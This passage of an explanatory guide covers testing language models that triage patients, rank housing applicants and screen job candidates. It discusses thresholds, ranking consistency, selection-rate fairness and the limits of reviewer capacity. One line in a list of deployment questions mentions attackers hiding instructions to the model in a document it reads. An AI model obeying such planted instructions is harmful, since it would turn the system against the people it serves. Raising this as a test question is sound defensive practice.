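The best threshold is a stated risk of 30%, far above the 5% that the formula gives, because this model overestimates risk. Only about 6% of the patients it rates between 30% and 50% are emergencies. If the hospital had left the emergencies over-represented, as in the last column, it would have chosen 15% and raised about 118 more false alarms per 1,000 patients than necessary. At 50:1 the 30% threshold is still better, but only slightly (228 against 236 for the 15% threshold), so a hospital that leans towards the higher ratio could reasonably choose either.

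A threshold found this way depends on the sample. With 100 emergencies, if the measured sensitivity is 85%, the true value could easily be 77% or 91%, and another 100 might favour a different threshold. To check how stable the choice is, the hospital can draw cases at random from its sample, with replacement, until it has a new sample of the same size, then choose the threshold again. The choice is fairly safe if a few hundred repetitions mostly give 30%, but if the results are spread between 15% and 50%, the hospital needs a sample with more emergencies. It can then measure the error cost of the chosen threshold on the patients held back for the final test.

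The hospital could now state its priorities in the prompt and let the model decide, or ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software apply the threshold. The second option is usually safer, because models follow stated ratios unevenly, whereas software applies the threshold exactly and records how close each patient was to it. However, the probabilities must vary enough to be useful, and those from weaker models tend to fall within a narrow range. The threshold is also valid only for one model version, one prompt and one way of asking for the probability, so the hospital has to set it again when any of these changes.

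The method assumes that staff can see every patient the tool flags. When queues are long, each false alarm does more harm because it delays someone who needs care, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Where the number of places is fixed, as with housing or grants, that number determines the cut-off instead.

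## Consistency of rankings

If a housing agency has twenty homes to offer, the twentieth household on its list gets one and the twenty-first does not. A language model can rank the households by several methods. The order may depend on the method, and it may change when the agency runs the same method twice.

### Scores, pairs and lists

The agency can have the model score each household separately, compare two households at a time, or rank the whole list.

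| | Scoring one at a time | Comparing pairs | Ordering a whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls for *n* cases | *n* | *n*(*n* − 1)/2, or double with both orders of each pair | 1, or several if the list is too long |
| Calls for 100 cases | 100 | 4,950 or 9,900 | 1 or several |
| Typical faults | Scores bunch together; the model never sees the competing cases | High cost; contradictory answers; favouring the case listed first | Results depend on the list's length and starting order; cases go missing |
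| Ties | Common | Possible if the prompt allows them | Hidden, because every case gets its own position |

Scoring takes little compute, and a new applicant needs only one more call, but whole-number scores are coarse. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, a 2026 comparison of ten models, used three models as judges. Each scored three diagnoses 30 times, and in some cases the scores split evenly between 3 and 4. If a dozen households tie at 8 for the last place, the agency needs a tie-break rule. It should choose the rule itself, because sorting software often leaves tied cases in the order of the original file, which may be alphabetical.

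According to earlier research cited in *Who can we trust?* (2026), pairwise comparisons tend to be more stable than scores and closer to human judgement. To make fewer model calls, the agency can compare a random sample of pairs or use a sorting algorithm, as in a system that *ListK* (2026) describes. Sorting algorithms skip any comparison whose result they can infer from earlier ones. One wrong answer can therefore place a household far from its proper position, and the algorithm may never make the comparison that would reveal the mistake.

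Testers commonly present each pair in both orders and count a tie if the verdict changes. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) recommends also listing these pairs separately, since the model cannot resolve them.

Having a model order a whole list takes the fewest calls, but *ListK* describes general-purpose models as poor at it. The prompts also usually give the model no way to express uncertainty. A typical prompt, printed in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025), instructs the model to include every passage and return only the order.

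A model's rankings can change considerably depending on whether it scores answers or compares them in pairs. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models judge six answers to each of 650 questions. When the answers came from models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores agreed with its own comparisons on 69% of pairs. When all six came from one model, and so were similar in quality, they agreed on only 33%. Tied scores probably account for some of the disagreement, but a test that uses scores is still a poor guide to how a tool that compares pairs will perform.

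### Combining answers about pairs

Suppose a model compares five households, A to E, in all ten pairs. Nine of its answers fit the order A, B, C, D, E, but the tenth ranks E above A. A and B then win three comparisons each, C wins two, and D and E win one each.

The **Borda count** ranks households by the number of comparisons they win. By this count, A and B tie for first, C is third, and D and E tie for last.

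The **Bradley-Terry model** gives each household a strength *θ* and assumes that

probability that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*))).

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Software finds the strengths that best fit the answers. When the model has judged every pair equally often, the method gives the same order as Borda's. It is more useful when the model has judged only some pairs, because it takes the strength of the opponents into account. It fails if one household wins every comparison, because no finite strength is high enough.

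**Rank Centrality** scores households by moving a marker between them. At each step, the method picks another household at random and moves the marker there if that household beat the current one. Each household's score is the share of time the marker spends on it in the long run. In the example, A gets 43%, B 29%, E 14%, C 10% and D 5%. E comes third because it beat A, the strongest household. With three places to give, the Borda count would choose A, B and C, while Rank Centrality would choose A, B and E.

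The choice of method for combining comparisons usually matters less with more cases. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) simulated tournaments of 50 cases and found the three methods almost equally accurate and stable. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) compared five methods on real models' judgements of text summaries and found none that was consistently best. For one of the four models, all five methods produced rankings that agreed with human rankings hardly better than chance, so changing the method did not make up for poor comparisons.

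### From a tournament to an AUROC

A model that answers only "yes" or "no" has a single operating point, so a tester cannot draw a curve of sensitivity against false alarms. Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, get round this with Elo ratings, which chess players use. Every case starts with a rating near 1,000. In each round, the software pairs up the cases and the model picks the one more likely to be positive. The expected result for case A against case B is

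*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)),

and A's rating then changes by 32 × (*result* − *P*), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A win against an equal adds 16 points, and a win against a case rated 200 points higher adds about 24.

The final ratings serve as scores. If a test set contains 20 emergencies and 100 other patients, there are 2,000 ways to pick one of each. If the emergency has the higher rating in 1,800 of these pairs, the AUROC is 0.90.

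Yoon and colleagues tried this on claims from clinical trials, asking models to decide whether a publication supported each claim. When asked directly, the small model Llama 3.2 3B said "yes" far too often and was right only 49% of the time. The ranking from its tournament had an AUROC of 0.85, so it could rank the claims much better than it could classify them. F1 also rose, from 0.50 to 0.67 for Llama and from 0.70 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. These gains are probably inflated, because the researchers chose the best round and cut-off on the same data. The AUROC levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds, and pairing cases at random worked about as well as more sophisticated schedules.

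If the model can state useful probabilities, asking for them takes much less computation than running a tournament of comparisons. A tournament's AUROC also applies only to ranking by comparison, so a hospital should not use it to predict the performance of a tool that will judge patients one at a time.

### Circular triads and agreement between runs

A circular triad is a group of three cases in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. No ranking can agree with all three answers. The comparisons of the five households contain three circular triads, A-B-E, A-C-E and A-D-E, all caused by the one answer that put E above A.

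Nobody has to search for them, because the numbers of wins are enough. In any group of three that is not circular, one case beats both of the others. A case with *s* wins does this in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 groups, so

circular triads = number of groups of three − sum of *s*(*s* − 1)/2 over all cases.

Here that gives 10 − (3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 3. The largest possible number is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 when *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 when it is even, which is 5 for five cases. The coefficient of consistency is

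*ζ* = 1 − circular triads / largest possible number = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

A coefficient of 1 means no contradictions, and 0 means as many as possible. Random answers make a quarter of all groups circular on average, which gives a coefficient of 0.5 with five cases but only 0.09 with thirty. So 0.4 would be a poor result for thirty households, but with five it can come from one odd answer in ten and means little.

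Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the same cases agree. It is the share of pairs of cases that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. As with Spearman's correlation, 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. A tau of 0.90 between two runs means that 95% of pairs kept their order.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it put the households in a new random order before each run and answered according to that order, its answers within a run would never contradict each other, but tau between runs would be about zero.

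### Tests on housing and emergency records

Pokharel and colleagues measured both kinds of consistency on the St. Louis housing records from *Street-Level AI* and on emergency visits to a Boston hospital. The housing records again formed three sets, for single adults, families and young people. The fourth set was 500 patients drawn from 180,057 eligible visits. Three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared a random 40% of the pairs in each set. The researchers used Rank Centrality to turn the answers into a ranking, then repeated the process with a fresh sample of pairs. Each entry below gives the average coefficient of consistency, then Kendall's tau between the two runs.

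| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.839 / 0.853 | 0.929 / 0.898 | 0.877 / 0.903 |
| Families | 0.815 / 0.885 | 0.867 / 0.880 | 0.793 / 0.930 |
| Young people | 0.851 / 0.887 | 0.917 / 0.923 | 0.839 / 0.925 |
| Emergency patients | 0.839 / 0.896 | 0.900 / 0.895 | 0.819 / 0.897 |

On every set, Llama had the highest coefficient and Qwen had the highest tau. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that using only one measure could mislead a tester. But on the three sets other than families, Qwen's lead over Llama in tau was at most 0.005, which is too small to mean much with two runs per model, so Llama would be a reasonable choice for those sets.

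These rankings were far more stable than those in *Street-Level AI*, where two runs with Llama 3 8B on the same households had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.25. The new prompt defined vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homeless services again within two years despite help, and asked which household was more vulnerable. The earlier prompt asked which household should get transitional housing. Other details changed too, but the clearer criterion probably explains much of the improvement.

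A model's answer sometimes named one household while its explanation supported the other, so the researchers used a second model to extract the decision from each response. The published instructions for that second model still refer to transitional housing instead of vulnerability. A mismatch like this could introduce errors that neither measure would detect, so a tester should compare a sample of extracted decisions with the original responses.

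When Pokharel and colleagues looked at smaller groups of cases, the share of circular triads stayed about the same, while tau fell. They take the constant share as evidence that the models' contradictions are not confined to closely matched cases. That does not follow, because they drew the smaller groups at random, and a random group has on average the same share of circular triads as the whole set, whatever their cause. The same fact does make a cheap check possible, which they recommend in two stages:

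1. Take about 30 representative cases, have the model compare all 435 pairs and calculate the coefficient of consistency. If it is low, the comparisons themselves are unreliable, so change the prompt or the model.
2. If it is high, rank the full set twice, using a different sample of pairs each time, and calculate Kendall's tau. If tau is low, collect more comparisons.

The final ranking can still be stable when the coefficient is low. In the simulations, with the coefficient held at 0.5, tau between runs rose from about 0.55 with 20 cases to 0.79 with 100, because each case was compared more times. The agency might get a stable list from contradictory answers, but it would have less reason to trust the list.

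### Contradictions in larger models

The best evidence on larger models comes from tests in which they judged text rather than people. Feng and colleagues counted how often swapping the order of two answers changed a model's verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict in 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat in 14% and 44%. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 57% of the hard pairs. When a different person judged each order, the two disagreed on 15% of the easy pairs and 33% of the hard ones. Having a model write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair reduced the changes by 16%.

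Newer models can be fairly consistent when they score one case at a time. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), three models each scored answers to about 30 questions three times. Agreement between the runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.76 for GPT-5, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7. These were answers to a small set of questions about drugs, so the results may not apply to a queue of patients.

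Low average rates can also hide bad individual rankings. Gupta and Kumar had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged coherence, only 1% to 4% of groups of three summaries were circular (A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A) on average, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circular group. In the worst case, 17 of a document's 56 groups were circular, more than expected from random answers. An employer that ranks eight applicants for each of 30 jobs should therefore check each job's ranking separately, because the average can be low even when the ranking for one job is contradictory.

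Collecting more comparisons will not remove every contradiction in a model's rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random noise around a single order could explain the contradictions in seven open models' choices. In nearly every case it could not, even when the prompt and the order of presentation stayed fixed. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

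Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model behaves as if it mixed several internally consistent rankings. A mixture often predicted new answers better than a single ranking, although for Gemma 4 31B one ranking was enough on three of the four tasks. If a model ranking people for housing mixed a ranking based on illness with one based on time homeless, averaging more answers would produce a stable compromise that nobody had chosen. The agency would do better to decide how to weigh illness against time homeless and put that in the prompt.

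### Identical requests at temperature 0

A model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from many candidates. It gives each candidate a raw score *z*, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores:

probability of candidate *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all candidates.

As *T* approaches 0, the top candidate's probability approaches 1, so at temperature 0 the model takes the top candidate. Identical requests should then produce identical answers, but sometimes they don't.

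Rounding is one reason a model can rank the same cases differently when it is given them again. A computer that kept only three digits would add 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right and get 1.00, because it would round away each small addition. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 1.01. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Servers also process several users' requests together in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the choice when two candidates have nearly equal scores. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that reusing stored calculations from an earlier request can also change an answer, even when the server handles one request at a time.

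Setting the temperature to 0 makes scores and rankings much more consistent, though some models, such as GPT-5, don't let users set it. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026), a system called RadMatch scored 50 pairs of reports five times. With its default settings, only 10% of pairs got the same score every time, and the rank agreement between runs was 0.66. At temperature 0, 82% got the same score every time, and the rank agreement was 0.97.

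A model's overall score can stay stable while its individual answers change between runs. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with identical settings on two sets of clinical questions. The standard deviation of the overall score was at most 0.4 percentage points, but the final answer was the same in all five runs for only 30% to 75% of questions, depending on the question set and how the model received its information.

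Temperature 0 can also hide uncertainty. If a model gives household A a 51% chance of being the right choice and household B 49%, it will almost always answer "A", and the agency may mistake a near tie for a firm preference. The tester should repeat the requests at the live settings and at different times of day, because server load affects how requests are batched. The tester should also record the probabilities behind the answers if the software provides them.

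### Consistent but wrong, and the cut-off

A ranking can be consistent and still be wrong. A model that put households in alphabetical order would score 1 on both measures of consistency. More realistically, a model might always overrate households whose caseworkers write long notes, and repeating the ranking would repeat the mistake. In Pokharel and colleagues' simulations, more consistent tournaments produced more accurate rankings, but the simulated errors were random departures from the true order, whereas real errors are often systematic.

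Contradictions set a minimum number of errors. At least one of the ten answers about households A to E must be wrong, though as many as nine could be. Feng and colleagues propose consistency as a stand-in for accuracy, because across thirteen models the less consistent ones also made more errors, with a correlation of about 0.88. Those models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found a weaker relationship when six smaller models ranked school texts and student essays that people had already rated. Overall consistency had a correlation of 0.56 with ranking accuracy, which was not statistically significant with so few models.

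Consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart predicted accuracy (0.90), while consistency on close pairs hardly did (0.25). When the order changed, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs of school texts and GPT-5.4-nano in 78%, but Gemma's ranking was nearly as accurate. Brocai and Becker argue that changed verdicts on close pairs do little damage because they mostly average out over a whole ranking.

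That is a good argument for a league table, but not for an agency with a fixed number of places. Suppose the agency ranks 100 households for 10 places, and a second run swaps the households in positions 8 to 10 with those in positions 11 to 13. Only 9 of the 4,950 pairs change order, so tau is 0.996, but three of the ten places go to different households. If the second run instead reversed the bottom half of the list, tau would fall to 0.51, but the same ten households would get places. The coefficient of consistency is no better here, because swapping two neighbours in an otherwise consistent ranking creates no circular triads.

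The agency should therefore also report how many households are selected in every run, and use any spare comparisons on the households near the cut-off. If the model still cannot rank these households consistently, its order is no reason to house one before another, and the agency needs another way to decide.

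## Selection when places or reviewers are limited

When an agency has a fixed number of homes, giving one to the wrong household usually leaves out a household that should have had it. The agency therefore needs to measure which households get the homes.

### Precision and recall among the top k

Let *k* be the number of places. Precision among the top *k* is the share of the selected cases that are truly positive. Recall among the top *k* is the share of all truly positive cases that get a place.

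Suppose 100 households apply for 20 homes, and 30 of the households would become homeless again without one. If the model's top 20 include 12 of those 30, precision is 12/20, or 60%, and recall is 12/30, or 40%. With only 20 homes, recall cannot exceed 20/30, or 67%, so a tester should report that maximum next to the result. Drawing lots would give a precision of 30% and a recall of 20% on average.

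The model in this example makes 8 wrong selections and 18 misses, and each additional correct selection would remove one of each. So if two models fill the same 20 homes, the one with more correct selections is better, however the agency weighs misses against wrong selections. A hospital setting a triage threshold does have to decide how many false alarms a miss is worth.

A model with a higher AUROC can be worse at filling limited places, because the AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the ranking. Suppose ten households, three of them in serious need, compete for two homes, which go to the two households ranked highest. Model X ranks the three in serious need 1st, 2nd and 10th, and model Y ranks them 3rd, 4th and 5th. Y has the higher AUROC (0.71 against 0.67), but using its ranking would give neither home to a household in serious need, while using X's would give both homes to such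 households.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get a place. The selection-rate ratio divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, which American regulators use to decide when hiring deserves closer scrutiny, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the gap is also too large to be chance. The usual test of chance is

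*z* = (difference between the two rates) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *p* is the selection rate of both groups combined and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants. A *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant.

The ratio should be calculated for each job, because the overall ratio can hide gaps in individual jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose algorithms (not language models) score applicants on how they play online games. Across all applications, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the rule. But when the researchers tested positions one at a time, about 11% of those with enough data failed the rule for Black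 applicants, even after a correction for the number of tests. More than a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that failed. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the true figures could be somewhat different.

A comparison of average scores can miss a gap between groups. Suppose two groups both have an average score of 0, and their scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, is 1.0 in group A and 0.8 in group B. Group B's spread might be smaller because the model gave middling scores to applicants whose schools and employers were unfamiliar to it. The table shows the result at four cut-offs.

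| Cut-off | Selected from A | Selected from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 26.6% | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 10.6% | 0.67 |
| 1.6 | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.42 |

The same scores pass the four-fifths rule when nearly a third of applicants get places and fail badly when only a few do. The tester therefore has to use the real cut-off and enough applicants to detect a gap. With 1,000 people in each group, selecting 55 from A and 23 from B gives a *z* of 3.7, clear evidence of a gap. With 100 in each group, selecting 5 from A and 2 from B gives a *z* of only about 1.2, although the ratio of selection rates is about the same.

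A low ratio doesn't show that the model is at fault, because one group may have more qualified applicants. A tester with a trustworthy record of who is qualified can account for this by comparing the groups' selection rates among qualified applicants only. The difference between those rates is called the equal opportunity gap.

### Bias measures that failed to predict selection gaps

In *The Mismeasure of Man and Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) tested whether common bias measures predict who gets limited places. They used two tasks and ten open language models with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters.

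In the résumé task, GPT-3.5 wrote six résumés of varying strength for each of four jobs, and the researchers added names signalling one of eight combinations of race and gender. Each round had eight applicants, one from each group, competing for one or two interviews. In the essay task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten Asian countries and territories, in pools of ten. The researchers simulated many rounds of selection and checked how closely each bias measure followed the actual gaps in selection rates.

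They also proposed an index of their own. It compares every member of group A with every member of group B:

index = (pairs in which A's member scores higher − pairs in which B's member scores higher) / all pairs.

The index runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means neither group tends to rank higher. Suppose three applicants from group A score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10, and three from group B all score 0.98. B has the higher average (0.98 against 0.69), but if each applicant from A is compared with each from B, A's applicant scores higher in six of the nine pairs and lower in three, so the index is 0.33 in A's favour. If the two highest scorers are interviewed, both will be from A.

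The table gives the correlation of two measures with the gap in selection rates when there was one place.

| | Average score gap | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés, scored one at a time | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Résumés, compared in pairs | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Essays, scored one at a time | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Essays, compared in pairs | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The average gap failed only when the models scored résumés one at a time. Two measures that compare whole score distributions also failed in that setting. In one case, Llama 2 7B gave Black and Hispanic men higher average scores than White men but selected White men more often. For two of the four jobs, the two most biased models came out as the two least biased on all three common measures. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, the published version of the work, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) attribute the failure to skewed scores.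 Most résumés scored near the top, and a few very low scores moved the averages without affecting who was selected.

The index did well partly because it uses the order of the scores, as the selection itself does. But it fails in the example of two groups with equal averages and different spreads. Neither group has the higher score in more of the pairs, so the index is 0 and misses the gap, as the averages do. If the employer knows how many places it has, it's simpler and safer to simulate the selection and compare the groups' selection rates directly. The models in these experiments are small and now old, but lopsided scores would mislead a tester in the same way with any model.

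A test can also miss a gap between groups because it isn't selective enough. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), which tested résumés with personal details removed, most models advanced every candidate when they had to answer yes or no, so no difference between groups could appear. Allowing ties can also change the result. Castleman and colleagues found that, for software engineering jobs, models selected White applicants more often than Black applicants when they could declare a tie, but not when they had to pick a winner.

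### Language models against a commercial hiring model

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models with Match Score, a model that the company Eightfold sells to employers. The study used roughly 10,000 real pairs of applicants and jobs from 2023 and 2024, with names and other personal details removed. It counted an applicant as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview or an offer.

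| | AUROC | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

All four authors work for Eightfold, and the comparison favoured its product in some ways. Eightfold had trained Match Score on earlier hiring data, while the language models received only a general prompt. If the employers saw Match Scores when they chose whom to interview, the outcomes would also favour Match Score. The language models tested are now several generations old.

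The cut-off is a bigger problem for anyone with few places to fill. Anzenberg and colleagues counted every applicant at or above a model's median score as selected. Because many scores were tied, this selected about 54% of applicants with Llama 4 Maverick and 68% with GPT-4o. As the example of equal averages shows, a ratio near 1 at such a generous cut-off is little guide to the ratio when one applicant in twenty gets an interview. Some of the ratios are also uncertain. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 compares Native American applicants with Asian applicants, and its margin of error runs from about 0.70 to 0.85, a range that includes the four-fifths threshold. The study is reasonable evidence that removing names doesn't guarantee similar selection rates, but it gives employers little basis for choosing between products.

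### When many employers use similar models

An applicant rejected by one employer can try another, but this helps less if the second employer's model makes the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers who all advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

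If 20 employers each rejected 75% of applicants independently at random, all 20 would reject the same applicant only 0.3% of the time (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants were rejected by all of them. Some of those applicants were unsuited to the job, so not all of the 20% is error. But the models' departures from human ratings were also correlated, and more so for the more accurate models. Buying a model from a different company therefore gives less protection against shared errors than it seems to, and may give even less when the models are better.

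Employers have jobs to fill, so using the same model affects more than whether every employer rejects an applicant. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each employer hired one person. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred if all the employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. But employers were worse at hiring the best applicants when they all used one model than when they used several.

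In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the source of the agreement by comparing ten open models before and after post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give better answers. Each model repeatedly chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after.

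Most of that rise seems to come from agreement about qualifications. One of the two applicants has to lose, so even ten perfect models would unanimously reject half of all applicants. The 17.3% is therefore not an error rate. The difference by age is more worrying, because the researchers changed only the names and graduation dates on otherwise identical profiles, and the near-unanimous rejection rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. The profiles were short and every model had the same prompt, so the size of the effect in real hiring is unknown.

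Bommasani and colleagues studied real job applications made through pymetrics. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% from all ten, more than chance would explain. Some employers used the same algorithm, so an applicant rejected by one was also rejected by the others using it. When the researchers ran every applicant through every algorithm, each applicant was recommended by at least one. Applicants would have needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

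An employer can't tell from auditing its own tool whether other employers are rejecting the same applicants. A vendor with many clients can count the applicants rejected by all of them, and a regulator can do the same across vendors if it obtains their results.

### A better model or more places

An organisation that misses too many people in need can buy a better model or add places. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two by recall at a given capacity. Their prediction-access ratio is

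(gain in recall from more capacity) / (gain in recall from better prediction).

Suppose an agency could reach four more households in need by adding a few places, or two more by keeping the same places and using a better model. Adding places is the better purchase if it costs less than twice as much as the better model. That is plausible if the places are interviews with a caseworker, but homes would probably cost far more.

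The researchers applied this to German records of 274,515 jobseekers, using a statistical model to predict who would be out of work for more than a year, as about 15% were. The model explained only 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical of predictions about people's lives. Interviewing the 10% of jobseekers with the highest predicted risk would reach 28% of the long-term unemployed, and interviewing 25% would reach 56%. The employment office would have to interview about 40% of jobseekers to reach three-quarters of the long-term unemployed.

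When there were few places, adding more reached more of the people in need than a numerically equal improvement in prediction did. Better prediction helped most when the model was almost useless or the system was almost perfect. A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet reached only 1% to 8% fewer of the people in need than the complex model. But the researchers simulated better prediction by shrinking all of the model's errors in proportion, whereas a real improvement might help most with people near the cut-off.

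The conclusion also depends on the programme's aim. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), an earlier theoretical paper, limits its similar results to cases where the help benefits people, its costs are known and the prediction problem is well specified. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) simulated cash payments to poor households in Ethiopia, where the programme could survey more households at $13 each or pay more of them $100. If the aim was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, a small increase in payments did more than a small increase in surveys, and at these prices a typical programme divided its budget between the two about right. If the aim gave extra weight to the very poorest, the programme should have spent more on surveys. An agency should therefore decide how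 much it values helping different recipients before it compares models, or it won't know how much a better model is worth.

### Reviewer time, delay and cost per decision

Reviewers' hours are a limited resource too, and a small change in the number of alerts can cause a large change in delay. Suppose a bank's fraud reviewer clears 10 alerts an hour on average. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, in which alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average time from alert to decision is

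1 / (alerts cleared per hour − alerts arriving per hour).

With 5 alerts an hour, a decision takes 12 minutes on average. With 9 it takes an hour, and with 9.5 it takes two hours. With 10 or more, the queue grows without limit. A slightly lower threshold could raise the tool's sensitivity on a test set while doubling the time a customer waits for a blocked payment.

The test should therefore replay cases at the times they arrive in real use, with the real number of reviewers. It should report the median delay, the delay for the slowest 5% of cases, how many true cases get a decision in time to act, and the reviewer time spent per true case found. In the triage example, the tool flagged 215 patients to find 19 emergencies, so at five minutes per alert, finding each emergency would take about 57 minutes of a doctor's time.

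Running the model often costs less than paying people to review cases. Anzenberg and colleagues estimate that scoring 1,000 résumés costs between $0.80 and $21, or at most about two cents each. A recruiter paid $30 an hour who spends two minutes on each résumé costs $1 per résumé. But the saving depends on the ranking method. At two cents a call, scoring 100 applicants costs $2, while comparing all 4,950 pairs costs about $100.

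Published studies rarely report the delay and dollar cost per decision. Of the 49 sources in Gabani's survey, 18 dealt with fraud and investigations, 14 with content moderation and 17 with general problems such as security. None of the 18 fraud sources gave proper figures for delay or cost, though one gave the running time for a whole batch and one gave the amount of text the model processed. None had any evidence on calibration. Four of the 14 moderation sources had some evidence on efficiency or cost. In one, a livestreaming platform tested a small classifier on live traffic, and views of unwanted streams fell by 6% to 8%.

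Gabani proposes five questions as the minimum evidence for putting a language model into such a workflow:

1. How quickly must the whole process finish, and what share of cases will go to the model?
2. What does each decision cost at the expected volume, and is the benefit worth it?
3. Which outputs trigger automatic action, which go to a person, and which lead to nothing? Evidence on calibration belongs here.
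4. Do the model's explanations rest on real evidence, and would a test catch invented ones?
5. What happens when someone attacks the system, for instance by hiding instructions to the model in a document it will read?

The effects on people, such as reviewers' accuracy and workload, need to be measured separately. Even one of the most thorough fraud studies in the survey, which tested an automated investigator on 500 credit-card cases, did not measure the investigator's delay, dollar cost or resistance to attack. It did check whether the investigator's evidence and logic were sound.

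Gabani worked alone, so no second person checked how the sources were classified. Gabani also searched specifically for moderation systems in live use but did not search as specifically for the speed and cost of fraud systems, which may explain part of the difference between the two fields. Fraud detection inside banks is barely represented because banks publish little about it. They may well have measured delay and cost privately, so an organisation buying a fraud tool should ask the seller for those figures and for the number of alerts and reviewers they are based on.

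## Testing for discrimination with matched applications

When a screening tool selects fewer applicants from one group, the cause may be the tool or a real difference in qualifications. A correspondence audit rules out the second explanation. The tester submits applications that match in content but carry names associated with different groups. Because the tester assigns the names at random, a consistent difference in results must come from the names.

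### The method with human employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), tested employers in Boston and Chicago as follows.

1. They took résumés from two job sites, removed the personal details and replaced the schools and employers with ones in the other city. They also sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker group.
2. They picked first names that were much more common among either Black or White babies in Massachusetts birth records. They then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name, and dropped names such as Jerome that many people did not associate with the expected race.
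3. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements, usually with two stronger and two weaker résumés. A random draw gave one of each a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.
4. They counted how many applicants the employers called or emailed about an interview.

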